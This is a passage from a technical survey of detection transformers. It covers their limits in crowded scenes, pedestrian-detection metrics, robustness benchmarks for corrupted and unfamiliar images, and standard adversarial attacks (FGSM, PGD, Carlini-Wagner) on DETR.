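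### Too few queries and too coarse a grid

A detection transformer cannot report more objects than it has queries. This limit hardly matters on COCO, because no training photograph has more than 63 labelled objects and even DETR has 100 queries. But *DQ-DETR* (2024) uses AI-TOD-V2, a dataset of aerial photographs in which one image can contain up to 2,267 tiny objects. DINO's 900 queries could cover at most 40% of the objects in that image.

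DQ-DETR addresses this by estimating whether an image contains up to 10 objects, 11 to 100, 101 to 500, or more than 500, and setting the number of queries accordingly. The estimate was right for 90.5% of images with 11 to 100 objects and 86.5% of those with 101 to 500. Using five ranges instead of four lowered average precision by 1.4 points. The paper attributes this to less accurate estimates, which led to unsuitable numbers of queries.

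DETR's coarse features also make small objects in a crowd harder to detect. Its grid has one position for every 32 pixels. If two distant pedestrians are each 40 pixels wide and their boxes have an IoU of 0.6, their centres are only 10 pixels apart. About two times in three, both centres fall in the same column of the grid, and one feature token has to represent both people. A finer grid helps only somewhat. When Carion and colleagues doubled DETR's resolution, its COCO score on small objects rose by 2 points and stayed well below Faster R-CNN's.

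### Many copies of one object

The original DETR paper tests the model on an image with unusually many objects of one class. No COCO training photograph shows more than 13 giraffes, but DETR found all 24 in a synthetic image made for the test. Carion and colleagues conclude that the individual queries are not strongly specialised by class.

For the larger test, they took a square picture of one object and repeated it on a 10 by 10 grid. To show fewer than 100 copies, they masked randomly chosen cells, which kept the remaining copies the same size. They repeated this 100 times with different masks and counted the share of visible copies that DETR missed. The results were similar across classes:

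- With up to 50 copies, DETR found essentially all of them.
- Above 50, it missed more and more.
- With all 100, it found only 30 on average, fewer than when the image contained 50.

The limit of 100 queries alone cannot explain the last result, because 100 queries are enough for 100 objects. Carion and colleagues think the likely cause is that these images, and the detections they require, are far from anything in the training data. Training usually matches more than 90 of the 100 queries to "no object", whereas the full grid requires every query to detect an object. Carion and colleagues also observed that each query specialises in certain areas and box sizes, so some queries may be poorly suited to a small box in the one remaining cell.

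The test cannot separate the effect of the number of objects from the effect of an unusual image, as Carion and colleagues acknowledge. The objects also don't overlap, since each copy sits in its own cell. The test is good evidence that DETR can fail well before it runs out of queries, but 50 objects is not a general limit for photographs of real crowds. It also does not cover later detectors with 300 or 900 queries.

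### Scores for crowds

The usual metric on CrowdHuman is average precision (AP) at an IoU threshold of 0.50. Scores are much higher than on COCO because this threshold is lenient and CrowdHuman has only one class, people.

Researchers in pedestrian detection also report the log-average miss rate, written MR⁻², where lower is better. To calculate it, they vary the confidence cut-off and record the share of people missed (the miss rate) and the number of false alarms per image at each setting. They then average the miss rate on a logarithmic scale over settings that give between 0.01 and 1 false alarm per image. *Density-based Object Detection in Crowded Scenes* (2025) notes that this score is sensitive to high-confidence false alarms.

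A detector can score well on AP and poorly on miss rate. Suppose it finds all 23 people in every image but puts a confident second box on one person in ten. Precision is still 91%, so AP stays high. But there are 2.3 false alarms per image, which is above every limit at which the miss rate is measured. Meeting those limits requires raising the confidence cut-off until most of the duplicates are gone, which also removes correct boxes that score no higher than the duplicates.

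Some papers also report the Jaccard index, which *Dense Object Detection Based on De-homogenized Queries* (2025) describes as the overlap between the set of predictions and the set of real objects. If an image has 20 people and the detector returns 20 boxes, of which 16 match a person, the index is 16 / (20 + 20 − 16), or 67%.

### Results on CrowdHuman

Lin, Li and colleagues (2020), in *DETR for Crowd Pedestrian Detection*, expected DETR to do well in crowds because it has no NMS. They compared it and Deformable DETR with Faster R-CNN, and two later papers made similar comparisons:

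| Study | Detector | Queries | AP | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Faster R-CNN | none | 85.0 | 50.4 |
| | DETR | 400 | 66.1 | 80.6 |
| | Deformable DETR | 400 | 86.7 | 54.0 |
| Zheng and colleagues | FPN | none | 85.8 | 42.9 |
| | DETR | 100 | 75.9 | 73.2 |
| | Deformable DETR | 1,000 | 91.5 | 43.7 |
| Zhang, Wang and colleagues | Cascade R-CNN | none | 86.0 | 44.1 |
| | Deformable DETR | 500 | 89.1 | 50.0 |

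(FPN and Cascade R-CNN are detectors of the Faster R-CNN type.)

DETR is far behind in both studies that include it. This is probably due more to its coarse feature grid than to its number of queries. Deformable DETR, which uses finer grids, does much better, and even 100 queries is more than four times the average number of people in an image.

Lin and colleagues write that both transformers perform much worse than Faster R-CNN. Their results support this for DETR but only partly for Deformable DETR, which is worse only on the miss rate. It has a higher AP and finds more people (a recall of 92.5% against 90.2%). The other two studies also show a higher AP with a worse miss rate. Deformable DETR seems to find people whom the older detectors miss, but to produce more confident false alarms.

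The problem persists in newer work. *CrowdQuery* (2025) reports that on STCrowd, another pedestrian dataset, the miss rates of all the query-based detectors it compared were less stable during training and higher at the end than that of the box-based detector CrowdDet.

Scores from different papers are hard to compare, though. In the table, Deformable DETR's AP ranges from 86.7 to 91.5 and its miss rate from 54.0 to 43.7. These differences are larger than the gains from most of the remedies below. The number of queries and the training each account for some of the variation.

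### Where the duplicates come from

Lin and colleagues found that Deformable DETR's queries start out spread evenly over the image, while people gather in one corner or along a line. The decoder therefore has to move queries into the crowd, with little to indicate which query should go to which person. In their examples, some people ended up with more than three queries and others with none. On average, 34.9% of a query's sampling points lay outside the box of the person it was matched to, and 69.7% of those lay on someone else nearby, so about a quarter of the features it read came from locations on other people.

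Adding queries makes it more likely that one starts near each person, but it also produces more queries that are almost the same. Zhang, Wang and colleagues explain the difficulty with two identical queries on one person. One-to-one matching trains one of them to predict "person" and the other "no object". Being identical, both give the same probability p that a person is there, and the loss is

L = −log p − log(1 − p)

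With only one query, the loss would be −log p, and training would keep raising p. The second query multiplies that upward push by

1 − p / (1 − p)

This is 0.57 when p is 0.3, zero when p is 0.5, and negative above 0.5, where training lowers the probability of a correct detection. Both queries therefore settle at 0.5, and the detector outputs two doubtful boxes instead of one confident box. With DETR's tenfold lower weight on "no object", both queries would settle at 0.91, leaving two confident boxes on one person.

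Real queries are not identical, and the decoder's attention between queries helps suppress one of them. But the calculation fits the results Zhang, Wang and colleagues got by varying the number of queries in Sparse R-CNN, a detector that uses queries and one-to-one matching but pools features from image regions. Its COCO score rose up to about 2,000 queries, then levelled off and eventually fell. With 7,000 queries it scored 40.6, which increased to 43.1 when a filter removed near-duplicate queries.

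### Remedies and what they gain

Lin and colleagues made three changes to Deformable DETR. First, they raised the number of queries from 400 to 1,000 and let each one exchange information only with the 100 queries whose boxes were nearest. Second, in the last three decoder layers, they replaced the learned sampling points with a regular grid inside the box predicted by the previous layer. Third, they trained the earlier layers to predict only the visible part of each person. On their own, these changes lowered the miss rate by 6.7, 7.0 and 5.9 points, respectively. The final detector, which combines all three and was trained for twice as long, lowered it by 9.6 points, about half the sum, so the changes probably correct many of the same errors.

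Zheng and colleagues noticed that predictions with a confidence above 0.7 were mostly right, while the rest were a mixture of real people and duplicates. Their method accepts the confident predictions first. It then gives each remaining query information about the accepted boxes that overlap its own, so the network can lower that query's score if the person already has a box. Training follows the same order, matching the accepted predictions to people and then the remaining queries to the people left. With this method, Deformable DETR reached a miss rate of 41.5, while FPN with a modified NMS and several predictions per proposal reached 41.4 in the same comparison. Deformable DETR had the higher AP, at 92.1 against 90.7.

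The method also helped in less crowded scenes, lowering Deformable DETR's miss rate on CityPersons from 9.4 to 7.8 and raising its COCO score from 45.8 to 46.7. When Zheng and colleagues only added queries, going from 500 to 750 in an unmodified Sparse R-CNN, AP rose by 0.6 but the miss rate barely changed, at 44.7 and 44.8.

DDQ DETR reintroduces NMS in a milder form. It takes a candidate query from every position on the feature grids, sometimes more than 10,000, and before each decoder layer deletes those whose boxes have an IoU above 0.8 with a higher-scoring box. Two people whose boxes have an IoU of 0.6 are both kept. If the boxes are the same size and 100 pixels wide, one is deleted only when the horizontal offset between them is about 11 pixels or less. Because the filter also runs during training, near-duplicate queries no longer receive contradictory labels.

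*Selecting Learnable Training Samples is All DETRs Need in Crowded Pedestrian Detection* (2023) changes which samples the detector learns from. CrowdQuery adds a module that uses crowd density to guide the queries. The gains below are all relative to Deformable DETR, as trained in the same paper:

| Remedy | Dataset | AP | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 queries instead of 400 (Lin and colleagues) | CrowdHuman | 86.7 → 88.3 | 54.0 → 49.4 |
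| All changes by Lin and colleagues | CrowdHuman | 86.7 → 90.1 | 54.0 → 44.4 |
| Progressive prediction (Zheng and colleagues) | CrowdHuman | 91.5 → 92.1 | 43.7 → 41.5 |
| Training-sample selection | CrowdHuman | not given | 44.6 → 42.0 |
| DDQ DETR (Zhang, Wang and colleagues) | CrowdHuman | 89.1 → 93.8 | 50.0 → 39.7 |
| CrowdQuery | STCrowd | 89.6 → 91.4 | 39.5 → 33.2 |

DDQ DETR's gain looks the largest, but only part of it comes from removing similar queries. In the comparison, DDQ DETR uses 900 queries to Deformable DETR's 500, and it also has extra training losses and techniques from DINO. When Zhang, Wang and colleagues added the parts one at a time on COCO, removing similar queries contributed 0.7 of the 6.7-point total improvement. They do not give the same breakdown for CrowdHuman, where similar queries should matter more.

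Gains also tend to be smaller when the starting detector is better. Lin and colleagues' changes cut a miss rate of 54.0 by almost 10 points, while progressive prediction and sample selection each cut a miss rate of about 44 by 2 to 3 points. Adding sample selection to progressive prediction lowered the miss rate further, from 41.9 to 39.7. On STCrowd, CrowdQuery's improved detector had the best AP, but its miss rate was still 2.5 points higher than CrowdDet's 30.7.

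The Jaccard index suits a system that counts people in a square better than AP or the miss rate, because missed people and duplicate detections both distort the total. Transformers score slightly higher on this index. In the comparison by Zheng and colleagues, Deformable DETR scored 83.1, compared with 79.8 for FPN and 82.4 for FPN with the modified NMS.

### Pictures of hard scenes

Huang and colleagues conclude from pictures, rather than scores, that Le-DETR, their 2026 real-time detector, is robust and reliable in complex scenes. They sampled difficult images from COCO's validation set, with many objects, dim light or motion blur, and show the boxes that two versions of the detector drew on them.

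The Le-DETR paper gives no score for these images, no results from another detector and no rule for choosing them, so the success rate is unknown. If COCO's validation set had 500 crowded photographs and a detector handled only 10% of them well, there would still be 50 good pictures to print. The pictures also cannot show that Le-DETR is better than its competitors, since an older YOLO might have found the same objects. Some of the images combine crowding with blur or poor light, so it is unclear which difficulty the detector is supposed to have handled.

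Pictures can still support narrower claims. One image in which DETR detects 24 giraffes refutes the idea that it can find only as many as appeared together in a training image. A picture can also show that a failure occurs. Carion and colleagues print one of overlapping aeroplanes in which DETR outlines three badly and a convolutional model misses one. But measuring robustness requires counting how often a detector succeeds. Huang and colleagues could have done this with little extra work by scoring Le-DETR and RT-DETRv2 on every COCO validation image with more than, say, 20 labelled objects, since the labels already exist.

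## Degraded and unfamiliar images

An image can be difficult without occlusion if fog, a shaking camera or heavy compression has degraded it, or if it is a kind of picture missing from the training data, such as a sketch. Zou and colleagues found that DETR did better than YOLOv5 on masked photographs but mostly worse on degraded ones. Other researchers report that transformers handle the same degradations better than convolutional networks do. These findings are compatible because the studies changed different parts of the detector.

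### The corruption benchmarks

Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, built the tests that later studies use. They took 15 corruptions from ImageNet-C, a benchmark for image classifiers, and adapted them to detection datasets:

| Group | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
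| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression |

Each of the 15 corruptions has five levels of severity. Michaelis and colleagues applied the corruptions to COCO, Pascal VOC (an older collection of everyday photographs) and Cityscapes (street scenes). Researchers are not supposed to train on these corruptions, because the aim is to measure how a detector handles degradations it has not seen in training.

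The main score is the mean performance under corruption, or mPC. Dividing it by the clean score gives the relative performance under corruption, rPC, which is the same thing as retained accuracy:

mPC = (1/15) Σ_c (1/5) Σ_s P(c, s)

rPC = mPC / P(clean)

P(c, s) is the detector's score when every test image has corruption c at severity s. On COCO and Cityscapes this score is mAP, and on Pascal VOC it is average precision at an IoU threshold of 0.50.

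Suppose there were only two corruptions, and a detector with a clean score of 40 scored 36, 34, 32, 30 and 28 under fog and 24, 18, 12, 6 and 0 under impulse noise as severity increased. The averages are 32 and 12, so mPC is 22 and rPC is 22/40, or 55%. A reader can't tell from the 55% alone that the detector is fairly good in fog and useless in heavy noise.

The real benchmark averages 75 scores in this way. These are some of the results on COCO:

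| Detector | Backbone | Clean | Corrupted (mPC) | Points lost | Retained (rPC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 36.3 | 18.2 | 18.1 | 50.2% |
| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-101 | 38.5 | 20.9 | 17.6 | 54.2% |
| Faster R-CNN | ResNeXt-101 | 41.3 | 23.4 | 17.9 | 56.6% |
| Cascade R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 40.4 | 20.1 | 20.3 | 49.7% |

Replacing ResNet-50 with ResNeXt-101, a later version of ResNet, raised both the clean and corrupted scores by about 5 points. Cascade R-CNN keeps the ResNet-50 backbone but adjusts its boxes in several stages, which raised the clean score by 4.1 points and the corrupted score by only 1.9. Michaelis and colleagues conclude that a better detection head cannot extract more information once corruption has damaged the features from the backbone. If this also holds for DETR, its encoder and decoder can't compensate much for corruption either, since both come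 after the backbone.

Faster R-CNN loses about 18 points with each of the three backbones in the table, so the better backbones have a higher rPC only because their clean scores are higher.

### Strength of the corruptions

A corruption that changes the image more does not necessarily lower detection accuracy more. Fog and brightness alter almost every pixel but preserve edges and local detail, while impulse noise alters only a few pixels and has a drastic effect. On Pascal VOC, Michaelis and colleagues found a weak positive correlation (0.45) between the size of the pixel change and the accuracy that Faster R-CNN retained.

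Severity levels are not comparable between corruptions. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) applied 59 degradations from three collections to COCO's validation images and measured how far each degraded image was from its original. One of the measures is 0 for identical images and close to 1 for images with no structure in common. Gaussian blur from one collection scores 0.00 at severity 1 and 0.39 at severity 5, while fog from another already scores 0.30 at severity 1.

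Some of the severity scales don't increase steadily. A contrast change in the first collection nearly destroys the image at severities 1, 2 and 4 (over 0.99) but hardly affects it at 3 and 5 (below 0.01). Five of that collection's 24 degradations had no measurable effect at any severity. The ImageNet-C corruptions are more consistent, but Becker and colleagues found uneven steps there too.

Researchers can still use an average such as mPC to compare two detectors on the same images. But whether a detector appears more sensitive to noise than to blur depends on how strong the benchmark's designers made the noise and the blur.

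It is also uncertain how well these scores predict performance in real bad weather. Michaelis and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN on clear-weather driving scenes from BDD100K, a collection of dashcam videos. The detector scored 27.8 in clear weather, 27.6 in rain and 23.6 in snow. The rain score is limited evidence of robustness to rain, because many of the "rainy" images show only wet roads. A detector trained on daytime images scored 30.0 by day and 21.5 at night.

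A change in training gives better evidence that improvements on artificial corruptions can carry over to more natural ones. Michaelis and colleagues added a copy of every training image with its textures replaced by those of a painting. This raised Faster R-CNN's mPC on COCO from 18.2 to 20.4, its score at night from 21.5 to 22.5, and its score in dense, realistically simulated fog from 18.7 to 26.2. These results are all for Faster R-CNN, so they don't show that the benchmark ranks different detectors in the order that real weather would.

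### DETR and YOLOv5 under corruption

Zou and colleagues tested DETR with ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 backbones, and YOLOv5m, the medium-sized YOLOv5, on all 15 corruptions at all five severities. Both versions of DETR did better than YOLOv5m on the clean images but generally worse on the corrupted ones, and much worse under impulse noise. The paper plots these results as curves without listing the scores, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

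Zou and colleagues blame DETR's weakness to impulse noise on ReLU, the function it applies between layers. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so an extreme positive value passes through at full size. They did not test this explanation. A simple test would be to replace ReLU, retrain DETR and repeat the measurement.

There are reasons to doubt the explanation. Recent versions of YOLOv5 use SiLU, a smoother function that treats extreme values almost as ReLU does. For an input of 10, ReLU gives 10 and SiLU gives 9.9995. Faster R-CNN would have been a useful comparison because its usual ResNet backbone also relies on ReLU, but Zou and colleagues left it out of this experiment.

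In one clean photograph of a cat, an encoder position near the cat attended strongly to the rest of the animal. As impulse noise increased, its attention shrank to the immediate surroundings. This may explain why the detector stopped detecting the cat, but it doesn't show that the encoder is at fault, because attention weights depend on features from the backbone, which the noise may already have damaged.

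Noise is also a problem for detectors other than detection transformers. *VLOD-TTA* (2025) tested YOLO-World, a YOLO that finds objects from a text description, on the corrupted COCO images. At high severity, its mAP was close to zero for all three types of noise and for pixelation.

### Replacing only the backbone

Jeeveswaran, Kathiresan and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Vision Transformers on Dense Prediction Tasks*, ran a more controlled experiment. They kept one convolutional detection head, FCOS, and attached six different backbones to it. Three were convolutional, and three were versions of DeiT, the vision transformer from the patch-removal experiments. They trained all six detectors on COCO for 55 epochs at the same resolution and with the same augmentation, then tested them on the 15 corruptions at severity 3. Averaging the 15 scores for each backbone gives:

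| Backbone | Clean mAP | Corrupted mAP | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 26.0 | 14.4 | 55% |
| DeiT-T | 38.2 | 26.1 | 68% |
| ResNet-50 | 39.5 | 21.9 | 55% |
| DeiT-S | 42.6 | 30.6 | 72% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 41.2 | 24.6 | 60% |
| DeiT-B | 45.9 | 33.8 | 74% |

DeiT-T scores 1.3 points lower than ResNet-50 on clean images but 4.2 points higher on corrupted ones. Its advantage under corruption therefore can't be explained simply by better performance on clean images.

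The scores are also evidence against the ReLU explanation. ResNet-50 uses ReLU, yet in this experiment it scored about the same under impulse noise (19.8) as under Gaussian noise (20.6) and shot noise (20.8).

Jeeveswaran and colleagues did not contradict Zou and colleagues, because they varied a different part of the detector:

| Study | Backbone | Rest of the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | convolutional in all three detectors | attention in DETR, convolution in YOLOv5 |
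| Jeeveswaran and colleagues | convolution or attention | the same convolutional head throughout |

DETR applies attention after its convolutional backbone, whereas DeiT uses attention to compute the features. Attention may help in the backbone and do little or nothing after it, which would fit what Michaelis and colleagues found for detection heads.

Neither study fully isolates the effect of attention. DETR and YOLOv5 differ in their training as well as their design. DeiT and the convolutional backbones had the same training on COCO but different pretraining on ImageNet classification, and DeiT's included extensive augmentation. Jeeveswaran and colleagues attribute DeiT's robustness to its global attention, but they did not vary attention independently of pretraining.

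Transformer backbones can also lose their advantage when test images are larger than the training images. All six detectors were trained on images of 512 by 512 pixels. When Jeeveswaran and colleagues tested them on larger images, the convolutional backbones lost accuracy more slowly and overtook the transformers. They suggest this is probably because DeiT's position codes have to be stretched to fit a larger grid. On BDD100K's road scenes, however, the transformers again did better than convolutional backbones of similar size.

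### Sketches, tattoos and bad weather

Corruptions degrade a photograph but leave the shapes of the objects mostly intact. To test larger changes, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *COCO-O*, collected 6,782 images from the internet and labelled 26,624 objects in them, using COCO's 80 classes. They searched for phrases such as "cartoon + dog + car", so that many pictures would contain several objects instead of one in the centre. The images fall into six groups, or domains. These are the mAP scores of Faster R-CNN and DETR, both with ResNet-50 backbones:

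| Domain | Images | Faster R-CNN | DETR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather (rain, snow, fog) | 961 | 25.1 | 30.0 |
| Painting | 954 | 23.3 | 23.9 |
| Handmade (origami, toys, sculpture) | 961 | 16.3 | 15.7 |
| Cartoon | 1,996 | 13.9 | 12.3 |
| Tattoo | 918 | 10.1 | 11.6 |
| Sketch | 992 | 9.8 | 9.0 |
| Average | | 16.4 | 17.1 |

DETR leads by 4.6 points on ordinary COCO images (42.0 against 37.4) and by 4.9 points on COCO-O's bad-weather images, but it loses most or all of this lead in the other COCO-O domains. Its difficulty with COCO-O is therefore mainly with drawings and handmade objects, so it matters little for a camera on a car.

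A detector that does well on COCO usually does well on COCO-O too. To separate robustness from general accuracy, Mao and colleagues fitted a line to the scores of 11 classic detectors and measured how far each detector lies above or below it:

effective robustness = COCO-O mAP − 0.45 × COCO mAP

For DETR this is 17.1 − 0.45 × 42.0 = −1.8. DETR scores 1.8 points less on COCO-O than its COCO score predicts.

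Using this measure, Mao and colleagues found that the backbone matters most. Replacing Faster R-CNN's ResNet-50 with PVTv2-B2, a transformer backbone, raised its COCO-O score from 16.4 to 24.9 and its effective robustness from −0.4 to +4.3. Changing the detection head added at most about one point of effective robustness, and changing the neck, the layers that combine feature grids of different resolutions, added even less.

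Training also affects robustness. Adding the painted copies devised by Michaelis and colleagues to the training data raised Faster R-CNN's COCO-O score by 4 points. Mao and colleagues retrained YOLOX-S, a small YOLO, removing one augmentation at a time, and found that each contributed to robustness. Removing MixUp, which blends two training images into one, had the largest effect, lowering the COCO-O score from 19.8 to 17.7. Mao and colleagues describe heavy augmentation as a crucial factor in the success of the YOLO series, so it could account for some of YOLOv5's lead over DETR on corrupted images.

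### Does the end-to-end design reduce robustness?

Mao and colleagues conclude that the end-to-end transformer design brings no gain in robustness and may even reduce it. Their abstract states this as a general finding, but the experiments behind it are on DETR and Deformable DETR with ResNet-50 backbones. The paper also has results for newer models. The last column below applies the formula to the published scores:

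| Detector | Backbone | Extra training data | COCO | COCO-O | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR | ResNet-50 | no | 42.0 | 17.1 | −1.8 |
| Deformable DETR | ResNet-50 | no | 44.5 | 18.5 | −1.5 |
| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-50 | no | 37.4 | 16.4 | −0.4 |
| Sparse R-CNN | ResNet-50 | no | 37.9 | 17.5 | +0.4 |
| CBNetV2 | Swin-L | yes | 59.1 | 39.0 | +12.4 |
| DINO | Swin-L | yes | 58.5 | 42.1 | +15.8 |
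| DETA | Swin-L | yes | 62.9 | 48.5 | +20.2 |

Among the ResNet-50 models, the finding holds in a limited sense. Both detection transformers fall below the line, but their absolute scores on COCO-O are higher than Faster R-CNN's. A Faster R-CNN with a neck called NAS-FPN has a lower effective robustness (−2.0), so the transformers are not the worst in the comparison, although the paper says at one point that they are.

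Mao and colleagues suspect that one-to-one matching or the learned object queries depend too heavily on the training data, but they say the cause is still unknown. Sparse R-CNN is evidence against this idea, since it uses both and scores slightly above the line.

Long training is another possible cause, since DETR needed 500 epochs. When Mao and colleagues trained convolutional detectors for longer, robustness did not tend to improve, and they suggest that the extra clean accuracy may be overfitting to COCO. If 4 of DETR's 42 points came from training that helps only on COCO, its effective robustness would be lower by 0.45 × 4 = 1.8, which is the whole shortfall.

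The claim does not hold for the newer models. DINO and CBNetV2, a two-stage detector of the Faster R-CNN type, both use Swin-L, a large transformer backbone. They have nearly the same COCO score, but DINO scores 3.1 points higher on COCO-O. The comparison is far from controlled, because the two also differ in their training, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the detection transformer design itself makes a model fragile. DETA's result is weaker evidence about end-to-end detection, because DETA, though a detection transformer, brings back NMS and matches several queries to each object.

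Models with very large-scale pretraining score highest on COCO-O. EVA, whose backbone has about a billion parameters, scored 57.8, with an effective robustness of +28.9. GLIP-L, which learned from images paired with text, scored 51.4 on COCO and 48.0 on COCO-O, retaining 93% of its score. DyHead, an earlier detector with the same Swin-L backbone as GLIP-L, scored higher on COCO (56.2) but only 35.3 on COCO-O. Among models without extra data, the best effective robustness was +7.9.

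Mao and colleagues warn that the large pretraining datasets may themselves contain sketches and cartoons. If so, COCO-O measures how well a model handles pictures similar to some it was trained on, which is useful in practice but is not robustness to unfamiliar images. The fitted line is also less reliable for the strongest models, because the plot that introduces it includes no detector with a COCO score above 52. The prediction for a model like EVA is therefore an extrapolation.

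### Newer detectors

*SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), the most extensive recent comparison, covers 61 detectors. It adds eight corruptions that follow a scene's three-dimensional layout, such as fog that thickens with distance. With a ResNet-50 backbone, DINO, DDQ DETR and Co-DETR (another detection transformer) scored decently on clean images but generalised very poorly to corrupted ones. DINO and DDQ DETR did relatively well with large backbones. Transformer backbones generally did better than convolutional ones, though ConvNeXt-B, a modern convolutional backbone, came close.

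This agrees with the results on COCO-O, but the benchmark's main score is each detector's lowest mAP under any corruption at severity 3. A detector that scores 30 under every corruption but one, and 1 under that one, therefore ranks below a detector that scores 5 under all of them. Almost every model failed on the three-dimensional versions of fog and motion blur, so these few corruptions largely determine the ranking. According to the paper, using averages gives the same findings.

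Two papers compare RT-DETR with recent YOLOs. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) tested it alongside YOLOv9, YOLOv10 and YOLO11 on COCO images with a mixture of corruptions, and found that all four declined similarly as severity increased. Becker and colleagues ran the same four models on their 59 degradations to check that the trends they had found for YOLOv10 were not specific to it. They did not intend a ranking, and both papers present the results as plots. RT-DETR seems to lack the special weakness to corruption that Zou and colleagues found in DETR, but small differences between it and the YOLOs are possible in either direction.

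The original DETR also did badly on surveillance footage. In *OD-VIRAT* (2025), its mAP fell below about 10% under Gaussian noise and motion blur at severity 5, the strongest level, and Deformable DETR's fell to roughly a third of its clean value. These results are weak evidence of how either model handles milder degradation.

Detector rankings can also depend on the dataset. *Vision-Language Model for Object Detection and Segmentation* (2025) compared detectors that take text descriptions on corrupted versions of Pascal VOC, COCO and Cityscapes. YOLO-World did best in simple scenes, while Grounding DINO was more robust in complex ones such as COCO's. The paper attributes Grounding DINO's advantage to the transformer's ability to represent the whole image. But the two models also differ in their pretraining, which had a large effect on performance on COCO-O.

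These results change the ranking the early studies suggested. DETR with a ResNet backbone was less robust than YOLOv5, but RT-DETR declines much as recent YOLOs do, and DINO with a large pretrained backbone is among the more robust detectors. RF-DETR, with its DINOv2 backbone, also combines a DETR-style decoder with large-scale pretraining, so it is reasonable to expect it to do well on unfamiliar images. To find out whether the decoder contributes anything, researchers would have to train the same backbone on the same data with a convolutional head and compare the two detectors.

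## Perturbations too small to see

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image's pixels, computed to make a detector fail. A person may not notice the change, but it can lower the COCO score of DETR-R50, the original DETR with a ResNet-50 backbone, from 42.1 to below 1. The scores of detectors built entirely from convolutions also collapse, so it is less clear whether attention makes a detector easier or harder to attack.

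### What the attacker knows, wants and may change

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the detector's weights and can compute exactly how changing each pixel affects its output. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on another model, called the surrogate, and tries it on the target detector. White-box attacks usually do more damage and give a better estimate of the worst case.

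Attacks also differ in their goals. An untargeted attack succeeds if it causes any error, while other attacks are designed to cause a particular error, such as making every object disappear from the output or filling it with objects that are not in the image.

With a perturbation budget of 8/255, a pixel value of 100 can become anything from 92 to 108. Many papers put pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1, where the same budget is about 0.031. Other attacks have no fixed limit per pixel but try to keep the total change to the image small, so a few pixels can change a lot.

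### From a gradient to a perturbation

Training computes a loss, which measures how wrong the detector's output is, and adjusts the weights to lower it. A gradient attack keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image to raise the loss. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does this in one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y))

Here x is the image, y is the correct answer, J is the loss and ε is the budget. Each entry of the gradient ∇ₓ J is the rate at which the loss changes as one pixel value increases. FGSM uses only the sign of each entry. It raises a pixel value by ε if that increases the loss and lowers it by ε otherwise.

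Such small changes can have a large effect because there are so many of them. A colour photograph of 800 by 1,056 pixels has about 2.5 million values. Suppose that changing any one of them by ε changes the loss by the same small amount, u. FGSM chooses the direction of each change so that it raises the loss, and the total rise is about 2.5 million u. If the directions are random, most of the effects cancel out, and the loss typically changes by about 1,600 u, because 1,600 is roughly the square root of 2.5 million. In this simplified case, FGSM's perturbation is about 1,600 times as effective as random noise of the same size.

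FGSM relies on gradients measured at the original image, which may no longer be accurate after every pixel has changed. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and measures the gradient again after each one:

xᵢ₊₁ = Π(xᵢ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(xᵢ, y)))

The step size is α, and Π moves any value outside the budget to the nearest permitted value. With a budget of 8 and steps of 2, a pixel value of 100 can reach 108 after four steps and go no higher. If the gradient changes sign when the value is 104, the next PGD step lowers the value, whereas FGSM would have moved it straight to 108.

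The Carlini and Wagner attack (C&W) looks for the smallest change that causes an error:

minimise ‖x′ − x‖² + c · f(x′)

f(x′) = max(z_true − z_other, 0)

The first term sums the squared changes to the pixel values. In the second, z_true is the model's score for the correct class and z_other is its highest score for any other class, both before conversion to probabilities. If the correct class, "cat", scores 5 and "dog" scores 3, f is 2. Once "dog" overtakes "cat", f is 0 and the attack only minimizes the size of the change. A larger c gives causing an error more weight relative to keeping the change small.

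### Attacking a set of boxes

An attack on an image classifier succeeds when it changes one label. DETR produces 100 outputs, each with a class and a box, so the attacker needs a loss that covers all of them. DETR's training loss is one option, because its one-to-one matching already assigns each object to a query. Raising this loss makes the matched queries less confident in the right class and the unmatched queries more likely to predict objects that aren't there.

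The attacker can't always remove an object by suppressing one query. In the earlier example with a cat and a dog, query B's box fitted the cat almost as well as query A's. If the attack only lowers A's score for "cat", B may detect the cat instead. The attacker can avoid this by repeating the matching after each step or by pushing all the queries towards "no object".

The type of error also affects how far mAP falls. Consider a photograph with one cat, which the detector finds with a confidence of 0.9. If an attack makes the detector miss the cat, average precision for cats falls to 0. If the attack instead adds ten false cats with a confidence of 0.8, average precision stays at 100, because the correct box still ranks first. If the false cats have a confidence of 0.95, average precision falls to about 9, because the correct box ranks eleventh. False objects therefore lower mAP only when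 they outrank real ones, even though a robot might stop for a false object at either confidence.

### Classic attacks on four versions of DETR

In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers*, Nazeri, Zhao and Pisu (2024) adapted FGSM, PGD and C&W to DETR by attacking its class predictions. They tested DETR with ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 backbones, each with the ordinary feature grid and with a finer one (DC5). For test images, they used COCO's 5,000 validation photographs and 1,871 street scenes from KITTI, a driving dataset on which they retrained the detectors for 25 epochs.

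They also designed an attack specifically for DETR. It starts with one gradient step and continues with a modified C&W attack, which tries to spoil the boxes as well as the classes, using the predictions of every decoder layer. These are some of the mAP scores, with the attack settings in brackets:

| Dataset | Detector | Clean | FGSM (0.03) | FGSM (0.1) | PGD (0.03) | C&W (c = 5) | Attack designed for DETR |
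|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | DETR-R50 | 42.0 | 32.7 | 18.8 | 9.5 | 8.7 | 8.4 |
| | DETR-R50-DC5 | 43.3 | 34.1 | 20.3 | 9.4 | 8.1 | 4.7 |
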